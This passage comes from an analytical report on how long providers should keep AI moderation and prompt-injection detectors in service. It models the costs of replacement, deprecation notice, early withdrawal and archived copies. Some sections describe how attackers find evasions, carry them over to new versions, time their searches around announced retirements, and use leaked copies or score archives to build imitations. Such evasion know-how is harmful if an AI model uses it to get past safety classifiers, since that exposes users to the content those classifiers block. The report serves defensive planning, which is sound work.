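With these costs, the best service life at a constant break rate is never shorter than about 151 days, a minimum it reaches at a rate of 0.012. Fast attackers alone therefore never justify a fixed schedule shorter than five months. Misjudging λ in this range also raises costs only slightly. If the provider chooses 152 days and the true rate is 0.005 or 0.02, its costs are less than 1% above the minimum.

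The replacement cost has a much larger effect. If customers could carry their thresholds over without any work, C would fall to $30,000. At a break rate of 0.01, the best service life would then be 68 days and the daily cost would be $990. A provider that ignored its customers' costs would also choose 68 days, but the total cost to everyone would be $1,868 a day.

### When evasions carry over

If half of all new versions are already broken when they enter service, replacing a version achieves less for the same money. The break rate in the table is still 0.01.

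| Probability of starting broken (τ) | Best service life in days | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | $1,564 |
| 0.2 | 189 | $1,758 |
| 0.35 | 240 | $1,882 |
| 0.5 | 389 | $1,980 |
| 0.55 or more | No scheduled replacement | $2,000 |

At τ = 0.5, a new version provides an average of only 50 unbroken days, because half the versions provide 100 and the other half none. The best service life rises from 152 to 389 days for the same reason that it rose at a break rate of 0.02. Frequent replacement only helps if it stops attacks that worked on the old version, so high transfer makes it better to keep each version longer, even though attackers are doing well.

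In this model, τ is the chance that at least one working evasion carries over, so it can be higher than the transfer rate measured on individual evasions. For the attacker in the earlier example, who held five independent evasions with a transfer rate of 35%, τ is 0.88, and scheduled replacement isn't worthwhile.

### Replacing a version once it is known to be broken

Instead of following a schedule, the provider can wait until somebody discovers an evasion. The version then lasts an average of 1/λ days before it breaks and d more days until shutdown, where d is the time to detect the break plus the deprecation window. If τ is zero, the average daily cost is

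(C + bd) / (1/λ + d).

Suppose λ is 0.01 and detection takes ten days. With a 30-day window, d is 40 and the cost is $170,000 over 140 days, or about $1,214 a day. With a 180-day window, the cost is $470,000 over 290 days, or about $1,621 a day. The best fixed schedule costs $1,564 a day, so waiting for a discovery is cheaper only with the 30-day window.

The two policies cost the same when d is 152 days, which is also the best fixed service life, W. If you set the two costs equal and substitute the equation for the best schedule, you get d = W for any values of C, b and λ that have a best schedule. A provider can therefore compare the policies by checking whether the time from a version breaking to its removal would be shorter than the best fixed service life.

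This comparison assumes that every break is eventually discovered. If attackers keep even a few evasions secret indefinitely, a provider that replaces versions only after a discovery will sooner or later keep a broken one in service forever. It can prevent this by also setting a maximum service life. Suppose half of all breaks are discovered after ten days, followed by a 30-day window, and the other half never are. The best maximum is then about 183 days, and the daily cost is $1,479, still lower than with a schedule alone.

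### How long detection takes

The ten-day figure is a guess. Malware researchers have studied a related delay, the time between a file's arrival and when an analyst or an automated test establishes what it is. Botacin and Gomes simulated this delay in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, using Android apps in chronological order, split into 250 batches of 500. They retrained a classifier whenever a monitor detected that its verdicts had begun to drift from the true labels, and they varied how late those labels arrived.

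They measured exposure, which counts a missed malicious app again in every batch until the classifier catches it. The bd term in the cost formula is similar, since a broken version costs money every day until it is removed. With one of the two drift monitors they tried, a delay of 81 batches raised exposure by 50%, and longer delays cancelled the benefit of retraining.

A shortage of analysts increased exposure just as late labels did. When analysts could label only 70% of each batch, exposure rose as much as it did with a delay of about 31 batches. Provisional labels from a second classifier removed almost all of that delay. Sending analysts only the apps with the least certain classifications cut their work from 500 apps per batch to about five, but exposure was about 75% higher than with immediate labels for every app. This is especially risky with deliberate evasions, because analysts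 never see an input that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence.

These apps changed through ordinary drift, not attacks on the classifier, and a batch does not correspond to a fixed number of days. Botacin and Gomes write that reliable field data on delays was hard to find. They cite one study in which the response time was around 19 days for half of the antivirus products, and another suggesting that antivirus companies consider a week acceptable. With a 30-day window, the daily cost is $1,197 if detection takes seven days and $1,262 if it takes 19. Lengthening the window from 30 to 180 days adds about $400 a day, so within this range the length of the window affects the daily cost far more than the speed of detection does.

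The provider can also pay people to look for evasions. Mazzuchi and colleagues describe the standard model for parts whose failures show up only on inspection. Suppose a monthly attack exercise costs $5,000 and always finds an evasion if one exists. Breaks then go unnoticed for an average of 16 days, and with a 30-day window the total cost is about $1,378 a day. If each exercise finds an existing evasion only half the time, the total rises to about $1,512 a day, still less than the best fixed schedule costs.

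### Attackers who know the schedule

The calculation so far assumes that the break rate doesn't depend on the provider's plans, but attackers can read a retirement notice and adjust to it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time, but finds out what the other has done only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus a fixed penalty for each move.

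If one player moves at random times with a constant average rate, the other player's best response is to move at fixed intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues' equation for the best interval is the same as the one for the best service life with τ = 0, except that the players' roles are reversed and the cost of a move replaces C/b. They also find that the player should not move at all if the opponent's rate is too high, which corresponds to the limit of 0.022. A fixed schedule is therefore a sensible response to attackers who find evasions at random times, regardless of the schedule.

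A fixed schedule works poorly against attackers who notice when the defender moves. In the game, an attacker who learns when the defender last moved can work out the schedule, take over immediately after each of the defender's moves, and stay in control nearly all the time. Attackers of a detector can't usually do this, because they have to find a new evasion first. *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, from Tulane University, extends the game so that the attacker needs a random amount of time to succeed, which is closer to probing a new version. Knowing the retirement date still helps attackers, because they can start searching on release day, when an evasion will be useful for longest, and avoid starting a long search just before shutdown.

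The defender can counter this by making the timing unpredictable. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend resetting passwords at random intervals instead of following the common 90-day rule. If a detector's provider chooses each service life at random between 122 and 182 days, the daily cost at a break rate of 0.01 rises only from $1,564 to $1,568. Making the timing fully random, by giving the detector a constant small chance of retirement each day, raises the daily cost to at least $1,783.

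In simulations of the game, van Dijk and colleagues found that waiting a fixed time and then adding a random delay gave the defender a 15% to 140% better score than full randomness. A provider could similarly guarantee a minimum service life and then choose the retirement date at random. But announcing the retirement would reveal the date, and a long deprecation window would give attackers months to plan around it.

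Frequent replacement can also make attacks unprofitable. In the game, a rational attacker quits if the defender moves often enough, because each takeover costs more than it earns before the defender's next move. Suppose finding an evasion costs attackers $60,000 and using it earns them $1,000 a day. If the provider replaces the detector every 59 days, attackers lose money even if they break each version on its first day. Once they quit, the provider pays $1,525 a day and suffers no losses, which is slightly better than the best schedule against attackers who never give up.

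If an evasion costs attackers only $30,000, the provider has to replace the detector every 29 days to deter them. This costs $3,103 a day, more than the harm from leaving the detector broken. Attacks on AI classifiers can be cheaper still. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on a deployed classifier cost $330, which an attacker earning $1,000 a day would recover in eight hours. Frequent replacement also fails to deter people who don't attack for money.

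### Testing the other assumptions

The break rate rises over time if attackers learn. If it starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 every 30 days, as in the earlier example, the best service life is 111 days instead of 152, and the daily cost is $1,856.

The break rate can also appear to fall with age, for example if each new version is equally likely to have a rate of 0.1 or 0.001. The best fixed service life is then about 466 days. It depends mostly on the strong versions, because the weak ones break almost immediately. Using the average of the two rates would wrongly suggest never replacing the detector on a schedule, because that average is far above 0.022. If the provider can find the weak versions by testing them early, it can do better by replacing only those.

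The model also averages costs over many versions, while a provider may replace its detector only a few times. *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, by Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, shows that planning for one part at a time leads to earlier replacement than planning for the long run, if the parts wear out and their failures are obvious. If a detector's service life is fixed, the two approaches give the same answer, because every version lasts equally long. Replacing versions after a discovery makes costs much less predictable. If d is 40 days, a version that breaks on its fifth day costs $170,000 over 45 days, or $3,778 a day, compared with a long-run average of $1,214 a day.

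The formula for replacement after a discovery also assumes that all customers stay on the old version until shutdown and that attackers start probing the new version only after that. But the provider normally releases the new version before it shuts down the old one, so attackers can probe both. At a break rate of 0.01, they will probably break the new version during a 180-day overlap.

| Assumption | Cost per day, 30-day window | Cost per day, 180-day window |
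|---|---|---|
| Attackers start on the new version when the old one shuts down | $1,214 | $1,621 |
| Attackers start at release, and customers move on the last day | $1,471 | $2,518 |
| Attackers start at release, and customers move at a steady pace | $1,247 | $1,975 |

If everyone waits until the last day of a 180-day window, replacing broken versions causes greater losses than leaving one broken version in place for good, because most customers move to a version that attackers have already broken. Early migration helps a great deal, and a provider could encourage it without shortening the window for customers who need the time. But the last two rows probably overstate the danger, because attackers have little reason to work on the new version while their targets still use the old one. Attackers may also concentrate on the customers who have not yet migrated, in which case losses would fall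 more slowly than the number of customers on the old version.

Rare catastrophes are harder to handle. An average loss of $2,000 a day could mean a steady stream of spam, or it could mean a one-in-10,000 daily chance of a disaster costing $20 million. The two are equivalent in the model. But in the second case, a provider has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 days with a broken detector, and might conclude that evasions are harmless.

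If the disaster would cost $200 million, b rises to $20,000. The best fixed service life falls to about 33 days, which costs $5,692 a day. Replacing the version after a discovery, with a total delay of 40 days, costs $6,357 a day, but shutting it down as soon as somebody detects the break, after ten days, costs only $2,636 a day. The more harm an evasion can do, the stronger the case for withdrawing a broken version without the usual notice. For harms such as mass casualties, many people would reject any calculation in dollars.

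### Measured inputs and guesses

Researchers have measured some of the inputs directly or indirectly, but not all for the same kind of detector.

| Input | Available evidence | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, C | Apparently no published figure | $90,000, invented |
| Daily loss, b | Apparently no published figure | $2,000, invented |
| Break rate, λ | Success per query or per hour in attack studies, but not per day of service | 0.001 to 0.02, assumed |
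| Carry-over, τ | Transfer rates from experiments, but not between releases of a commercial moderation service | 0 to 0.55, assumed |
| Detection delay | About one to three weeks, from antivirus studies | 10 days, assumed |
| Deprecation window | The provider sets it | 30 or 180 days |

A provider can estimate its own break rate from experience, but only slowly. Suppose it notices that one version broke on day 60 and another on day 120, and it retires a third, still unbroken, on day 152. That makes two breaks in 332 days of unbroken service, or a rate of about 0.006 per day. With so few breaks, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.0007 to 0.022, which includes every rate in the earlier table.

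Keeping versions longer would provide better data if the provider looked for evasions. Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, notes that a failure in service is more informative than a planned replacement, which shows only that the part lasted at least until then. For someone who knows almost nothing about a part's lifetime, Fox suggests scheduling no planned replacements at first. That advice applies to parts whose failures are obvious. Evasions can go unnoticed, so a provider who kept a version longer without looking for them would learn nothing from the extra time, and the losses would continue.

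The best service life depends strongly on the daily loss, b, so b deserves the most attention. At a break rate of 0.01 with no carry-over, the best service life is about 33 days if b is $20,000, 77 days if it is $5,000, and 389 days if it is $1,000. Below $900, scheduled replacement never pays. In general, it pays only if b exceeds λC/(1 − τ), which at the same break rate is $1,800 when τ is 0.5. A provider that can't estimate the harm exactly may still be able to tell whether the daily loss exceeds that limit.

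## Rules for notice, early withdrawal and archived copies

After choosing a service life, a provider still has to tell customers how it will retire a version. It also needs a rule for versions that attackers break early and a plan for people who need the old scores afterwards.

### Notice periods and pinning

As of November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, such as coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can retire a model sooner if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

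The policy doesn't specify whether moderation models count as generally available or specialised. OpenAI gave users of text-moderation-007 about six months' notice. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. These look like ordinary, generally available models, and OpenAI's list of retirements includes no reason. A site that has tuned its thresholds to a moderation model would be wise to plan for three months' notice.

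OpenAI's customers can pin a version by calling it by its fixed name. Google lets customers pin a version number or follow an alias for Model Armor, one of the filters in the prompt-injection study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, each new version starts as "Latest" and later becomes "Stable". The previous Stable version then becomes "Legacy" and remains available for 90 days.

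A provider can change a detector without changing its version number, so pinning a version does not always freeze it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* shows that Google changed both v3 and v4 while each was still the Latest version. A customer who pinned v4 in October 2026 got a different prompt-injection filter on 12 November, still numbered v4.

Customers can also get more than 90 days' warning. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google announced on 3 August 2026 that v1 and v2 would retire on 29 November. It then delayed the promotion of v3 by 18 days and moved the retirement to 17 December. Customers therefore had 136 days between the first notice and the shutdown.

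The French AI company Mistral also offers moderation models. In its *Model lifecycle policy*, Mistral promises six months' notice and no silent updates for generally available models, but warns that aliases switch to newer models automatically.

| Provider | What a customer can pin | Notice before retirement | Calls to a retired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A dated snapshot | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Not accepted |
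| Google (Model Armor) | A version number, apparently fixed once Stable | 90 days after a successor becomes Stable | Go to the Stable version |
| Mistral | A numbered model | 6 months | Fail with an error |

The last column matters for customers who miss the deadline. Google's approach keeps a detector running, but the customer has never tested it. Under Mistral's approach, the result depends on how the customer's software handles a failed check. The site loses its protection if the software lets content through, and stops working if the software blocks everything.

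Even a long notice period doesn't make migration easy. Mistral deprecated its moderation model mistral-moderation-2411 on 31 March 2026. According to Mistral's notes on the old model, the replacement splits the category for dangerous and criminal content into two and adds a category for jailbreaks. A customer with a threshold for the combined category can't just copy it to the new model.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers guardrail versions, but these probably don't pin the classifier. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a "snapshot" of the customer's own guardrail. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that in November 2025 the company upgraded its content and prompt-attack filters "without requiring changes to existing configurations". This suggests that the settings stay fixed while the classifier behind them changes.

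Microsoft's notice rule has a similar gap. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* says that Microsoft deprecates an older API version 90 days after a compatible new one appears. The page doesn't say that choosing an API version keeps the detector unchanged, and Microsoft says elsewhere that it regularly adds defences to its prompt-attack filter as new attack types emerge. Customers of such services get new protection sooner, but they risk the same problem as researchers who used Perspective while Jigsaw was silently retraining it.

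### When a version has to go early

A guardrail can miss many new attacks if nobody may change it for six months. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail from the Chinese security company Sangfor that went into production on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, the company dealt with 15 new kinds of threat, or about one every six days. Its updates responded to attacks that the version then in service had let through on customers' traffic. At that pace, about 30 new kinds of threat would accumulate during a 180-day window. These are the vendor's own counts, and few of the 15 would justify withdrawing a version altogether.

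The safety exception in OpenAI's policy is meant for serious cases, but OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a safety concern. A tendency to give dangerous advice might count for a chat model, while the obvious candidate for a detector is an evasion that works on many inputs. Without a definition, customers can't tell how likely a sudden shutdown is, and the provider has to decide what counts during an emergency, when customers are pressing it to keep the old version running.

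A provider could publish in advance what would trigger early withdrawal. For example, it could promise the full notice period unless its own staff have reproduced a reusable evasion in a category where one success could cause severe harm. A trick that reliably gets weapons advice past a chatbot's classifier would cut the notice short, but one that gets insults past a comment filter would not. In the cost model, skipping the notice period for such a dangerous evasion more than halved the daily cost.

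Early withdrawal only works if the provider has something to switch to. The provider can keep a tested successor ready, or leave the classifier in place and add a narrow rule that blocks the known evasion. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco uses such rules in its AI guardrails. Its analysts write text-matching rules, like the signatures in antivirus software, to cover the time until a retrained classifier is ready. A rule affects only inputs that match it, so its side effects are easier to predict than those of a new model. The classifier's scores don't change, so customers can keep their thresholds.

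Rules of this kind suit attacks that reuse a template, but they would do little against a search that produces different wording each time. The provider needs a new classifier to counter such a search, and customers have to switch to it.

### Two versions in service at once

During a deprecation window, attackers can use any evasion that works on the old version against every customer still using it. Adding a better version can increase the number of harmful inputs that get past at least one version. The table shows this for the earlier example with 1,100 harmful inputs.

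| What decides | Harmful inputs that pass |
|---|---|
| The old version | 100 |
| The new version | 65 |
| Whichever version the attacker prefers | 130 |
| Both versions, blocking if either one flags | 35 |

A spammer who doesn't care which forum carries the message is in the third row, because some forums will be on each version. Someone who wants to post on one particular forum has to face the version that forum uses. The spammer's advantage disappears when the last forum switches versions, which is one reason a 180-day window was so expensive in the cost model.

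Google recommends pinning for "mission-critical systems", where an unexpected change would do the most damage. If the customers who run these systems wait until the end of the window to move, the oldest detector will be protecting the most important systems.

Google doesn't let customers create new templates (saved filter settings) for a Legacy version, so an attacker who didn't set one up earlier can't start testing inputs on the old detector. But v1 is still the Stable version in Google's Seoul region, where it has no retirement date. If v1 is the same detector there as elsewhere, attackers can keep testing it in Seoul.

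A provider could also apply the last row of the table during the window by running both versions. The customer would keep using the old version's scores for thresholds and records, while the new version blocked any input it scored as very likely to be harmful. If the provider set the new version to flag one harmless input in 10,000, the customer would see hardly any extra false positives. However, more than 35 of the 1,100 harmful inputs would get through at that setting, and the provider would have to pay to run two detectors.

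### Frozen copies for researchers

Much of the demand for long service lives comes from auditors and researchers, who need old versions to check earlier results rather than to protect websites today. A provider can therefore move enforcement to new versions quickly and keep the old ones available for research.

The most useful archive would be a working copy with restricted access. Query limits alone wouldn't separate attackers from researchers, who also send large numbers of inputs. Rescoring the roughly 100,000 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts would take 20 days at 5,000 queries a day. Some research queries also look much like an attacker's search for inputs that evade the detector. The provider would therefore have to check who the researchers are and what they plan to do, and keep a log of their queries.

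OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its public shutdown. It is unclear from the policy whether this applies to moderation models, and the cost might exclude many academics.

If a restricted copy leaks, attackers can study it offline and try the evasion methods they find on the current version. These methods are more likely to work if the two versions share many weaknesses, so the provider should test how often attacks that evade the old version also evade the current one before giving outsiders access to the old one.

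Another option is to publish scores instead of the detector. Hartmann and colleagues have done this for Perspective, which closes on 31 December 2026. Their archive holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets, and details of the queries. Collecting that many scores at 5,000 a day would take more than three years. The archive contains record identifiers but not the texts, partly because some datasets restrict access and partly to limit the spread of abusive material.

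A researcher can use the archive to compare a new detector's scores with Perspective's on the same texts, or to check a published result that used one of the 77 datasets. But it has no scores for texts that nobody submitted before the shutdown, so it doesn't help with next year's election campaign or with a test that changes one word in a sentence. It also lacks the scores that earlier versions of Perspective gave before Jigsaw retrained it. Researchers have to fetch the texts from the original sources, and some may become unavailable as social media posts are deleted. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison.

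A score archive can also help attackers while the detector is still in use, because they can train an imitation of it on millions of scored texts. This is a minor concern for Perspective because it is shutting down. A provider should wait before publishing an archive that large if its detector will remain in service or its next version will behave much like the last.

Hartmann and colleagues would prefer detectors that don't depend on one company. They ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, and want future research tools to be open. OpenAI lists a dated snapshot of its moderation model that customers can call directly, so their criticism that the service offers only a single alias, behind which the model can change, isn't quite right. But OpenAI can still shut the snapshot down, and after that nobody could repeat a measurement made with it.

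Releasing a detector's weights openly solves this problem permanently because anyone can keep a copy, but it also means the version can't be recalled. The publisher can take down the download page and announce that a version is unsafe, but it can't enforce a notice period or safety exception, because attackers will keep their copies and sites that never see the announcement will keep relying on theirs.

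Open weights therefore suit measurement better than enforcement. A research community can share an open classifier to compare studies over many years, while websites block content with a different model that its provider can replace. The two models should not be similar, because inputs that evade a public model often evade similar models too, as researchers found when they attacked Gmail's file-type model.

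Someone also has to maintain the archived copies. Hartmann and colleagues point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta started and handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. A similar body could look after retired detectors. The obstacle is money, since research grants usually end long before a reference tool stops being useful.

### The case against hasty updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines an update meant to help detect a new attack technique. The update made the company's software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines could not start up properly to receive the corrected update, so staff had to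 repair them by hand.

Customers could already choose to run a slightly older release of CrowdStrike's software, but these rapid updates went to everyone at once regardless of that choice. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing them in stages and let customers decide when and on which machines to install them. If the company had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

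In the outage, the software crashed before it could judge anything, although Swanda and colleagues cite it as a case of a vendor causing huge numbers of false positives. Their description better fits an accident in April 2010, when a McAfee update wrongly flagged an essential Windows XP file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. A detector that runs on the provider's servers is less dangerous because it can't crash customers' machines and the provider can restore the old version for everyone within minutes. But it can still block legitimate messages or transactions until somebody notices.

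Cisco's process for replacing a classifier takes days to weeks. Staff first run the new version on stored prompts and examine every kind of input where its verdicts differ from the old one's. Then they put it into "shadow mode", where it scores live traffic without affecting what users see. If the false positive rate, the detection rate and the overall share of flagged inputs look acceptable, Cisco moves customers across gradually and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. The system for controlling AI agents described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also uses shadow mode on a sample of traffic.

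In shadow mode, attackers never see the new version's verdicts, so they can't start probing it as they could in a public trial. Google made v3 of Model Armor publicly available for 116 days before promoting it to Stable. At the break rate of 0.01 per day used in the earlier examples, attackers who started on the first day would have had a 69% chance of finding an evasion by then, though Google's changes to v3 during the trial might have undone some of their work.

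Staging also delays protection. If a broken version causes $2,000 of harm a day, two weeks of staging cost up to $28,000. If a faulty update would cost each of 200 customers $10,000, or $2 million in all, staging is worth that delay when it has more than a 1.4% chance of catching such a fault. If attackers are already using a severe evasion, the delay can do more harm than staging prevents. In that case, a narrow rule that the provider can test in hours is usually safer than rushing out a whole new classifier.

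### Keeping the false positive rate steady

Staged release catches severe failures, but customers also have problems when a new version scores harmless inputs higher or lower than the old one did. Cisco says it recalibrates every release to prevent this. If a customer chose a setting that flags one harmless request in 1,000, the company wants the next version to keep that rate rather than flag one in 200.

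*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a calibrator that converts each detector version's scores to a fixed scale based on false positive rates. Suppose a new version scores 100,000 harmless messages and 100 of them get more than 0.62. A threshold of 0.62 then has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the calibrator converts that score to 0.50. If the next version reaches the same rate at 0.81, the calibrator converts 0.81 to 0.50, so customers who block at 0.50 don't have to change anything. On the same scale, 0.30 stands for a rate of 1% and 0.70 for 0.01%.

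The method uses only harmless inputs. Berlin's reason is that attacks are rare and change quickly, while ordinary traffic is plentiful and fairly stable. But low rates take a lot of data to measure. The number of harmless inputs needed is roughly

n = 4 / (r² × p),

where p is the target false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless inputs. A site with 1,000 harmless comments a day would need 64 days to collect them, so it makes sense for the provider to do this work for everyone.

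Berlin tested the calibrator on card-payment fraud detection. On 139,315 legitimate payments not used for calibration, a target of 0.1% gave an actual rate of 0.1005%, and a target of 1% gave 1.023%. These are good results, but the test used a single model and a random split of one dataset. It didn't compare successive releases or involve a guardrail. The legitimate payments used for calibration and testing also came from the same source, whereas a medical forum's harmless comments may look very different from the ones a provider calibrates on.

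Even perfect calibration keeps only the number of false positives the same between versions. Two versions can each flag ten harmless comments in 10,000 without flagging any of the same ones, and the new version may also miss attacks that the old one caught. Customers with strict requirements will therefore still want to test a new version on their own content. For other customers, recalibration could remove most of the work of resetting thresholds. In the cost model, reducing that work made more frequent replacement worthwhile.

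### Lessons from keys and certificates

Other parts of computer security already limit how long people may use something that attackers are trying to break. The US standards agency NIST publishes guidance on how long to use a cryptographic key, the secret number that protects encrypted data. NIST says the period should depend on factors including the strength of the encryption, how well the surroundings protect the key, how much data the key handles, how many copies exist and how the owner distributes new keys. It generally favours short periods, but warns that frequent manual changes can increase the risk.

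Most of these factors have a counterpart for detectors. The amount of data corresponds roughly to the number of queries attackers can make, and the number of copies to whether anyone can download the weights. NIST also sets separate limits for different uses of the same key. It suggests using a key to encrypt new data for up to two years, then keeping it for up to three more to read the old data. Auditors could likewise keep access to a detector version long after it stops making new decisions.

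A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a web address. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in steps. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The forum did this partly because the facts in a certificate become outdated and browsers don't reliably notice when an issuer cancels one early. Both reasons apply to detectors, which also age and can stay broken without anyone noticing. The forum gave website owners almost four years to prepare for the final step, so that they could automate renewals.

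The comparison breaks down over what replacement achieves. A new key is a fresh random number, so an attacker who has worked out the old one learns nothing about its successor. A new detector usually shares weaknesses with the one before it, and a rewriting program that fooled the old version may fool the new one straight away. A detector that a provider re-releases with the same weights under a new number gives no protection at all. (Certificates have a similar loophole, since a website can renew one without changing the key behind it.)

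Users also don't notice a new key, because it does the same job as the old one. A new detector changes some verdicts, and customers have to find out which. In the cost model, with a break rate of 0.01 per day and no evasions carrying over, replacing a detector every 47 days costs $2,319 a day, more than leaving a broken one in place. If customers could carry their thresholds over without work, the same schedule would cost $1,043 a day, close to the best possible $990.
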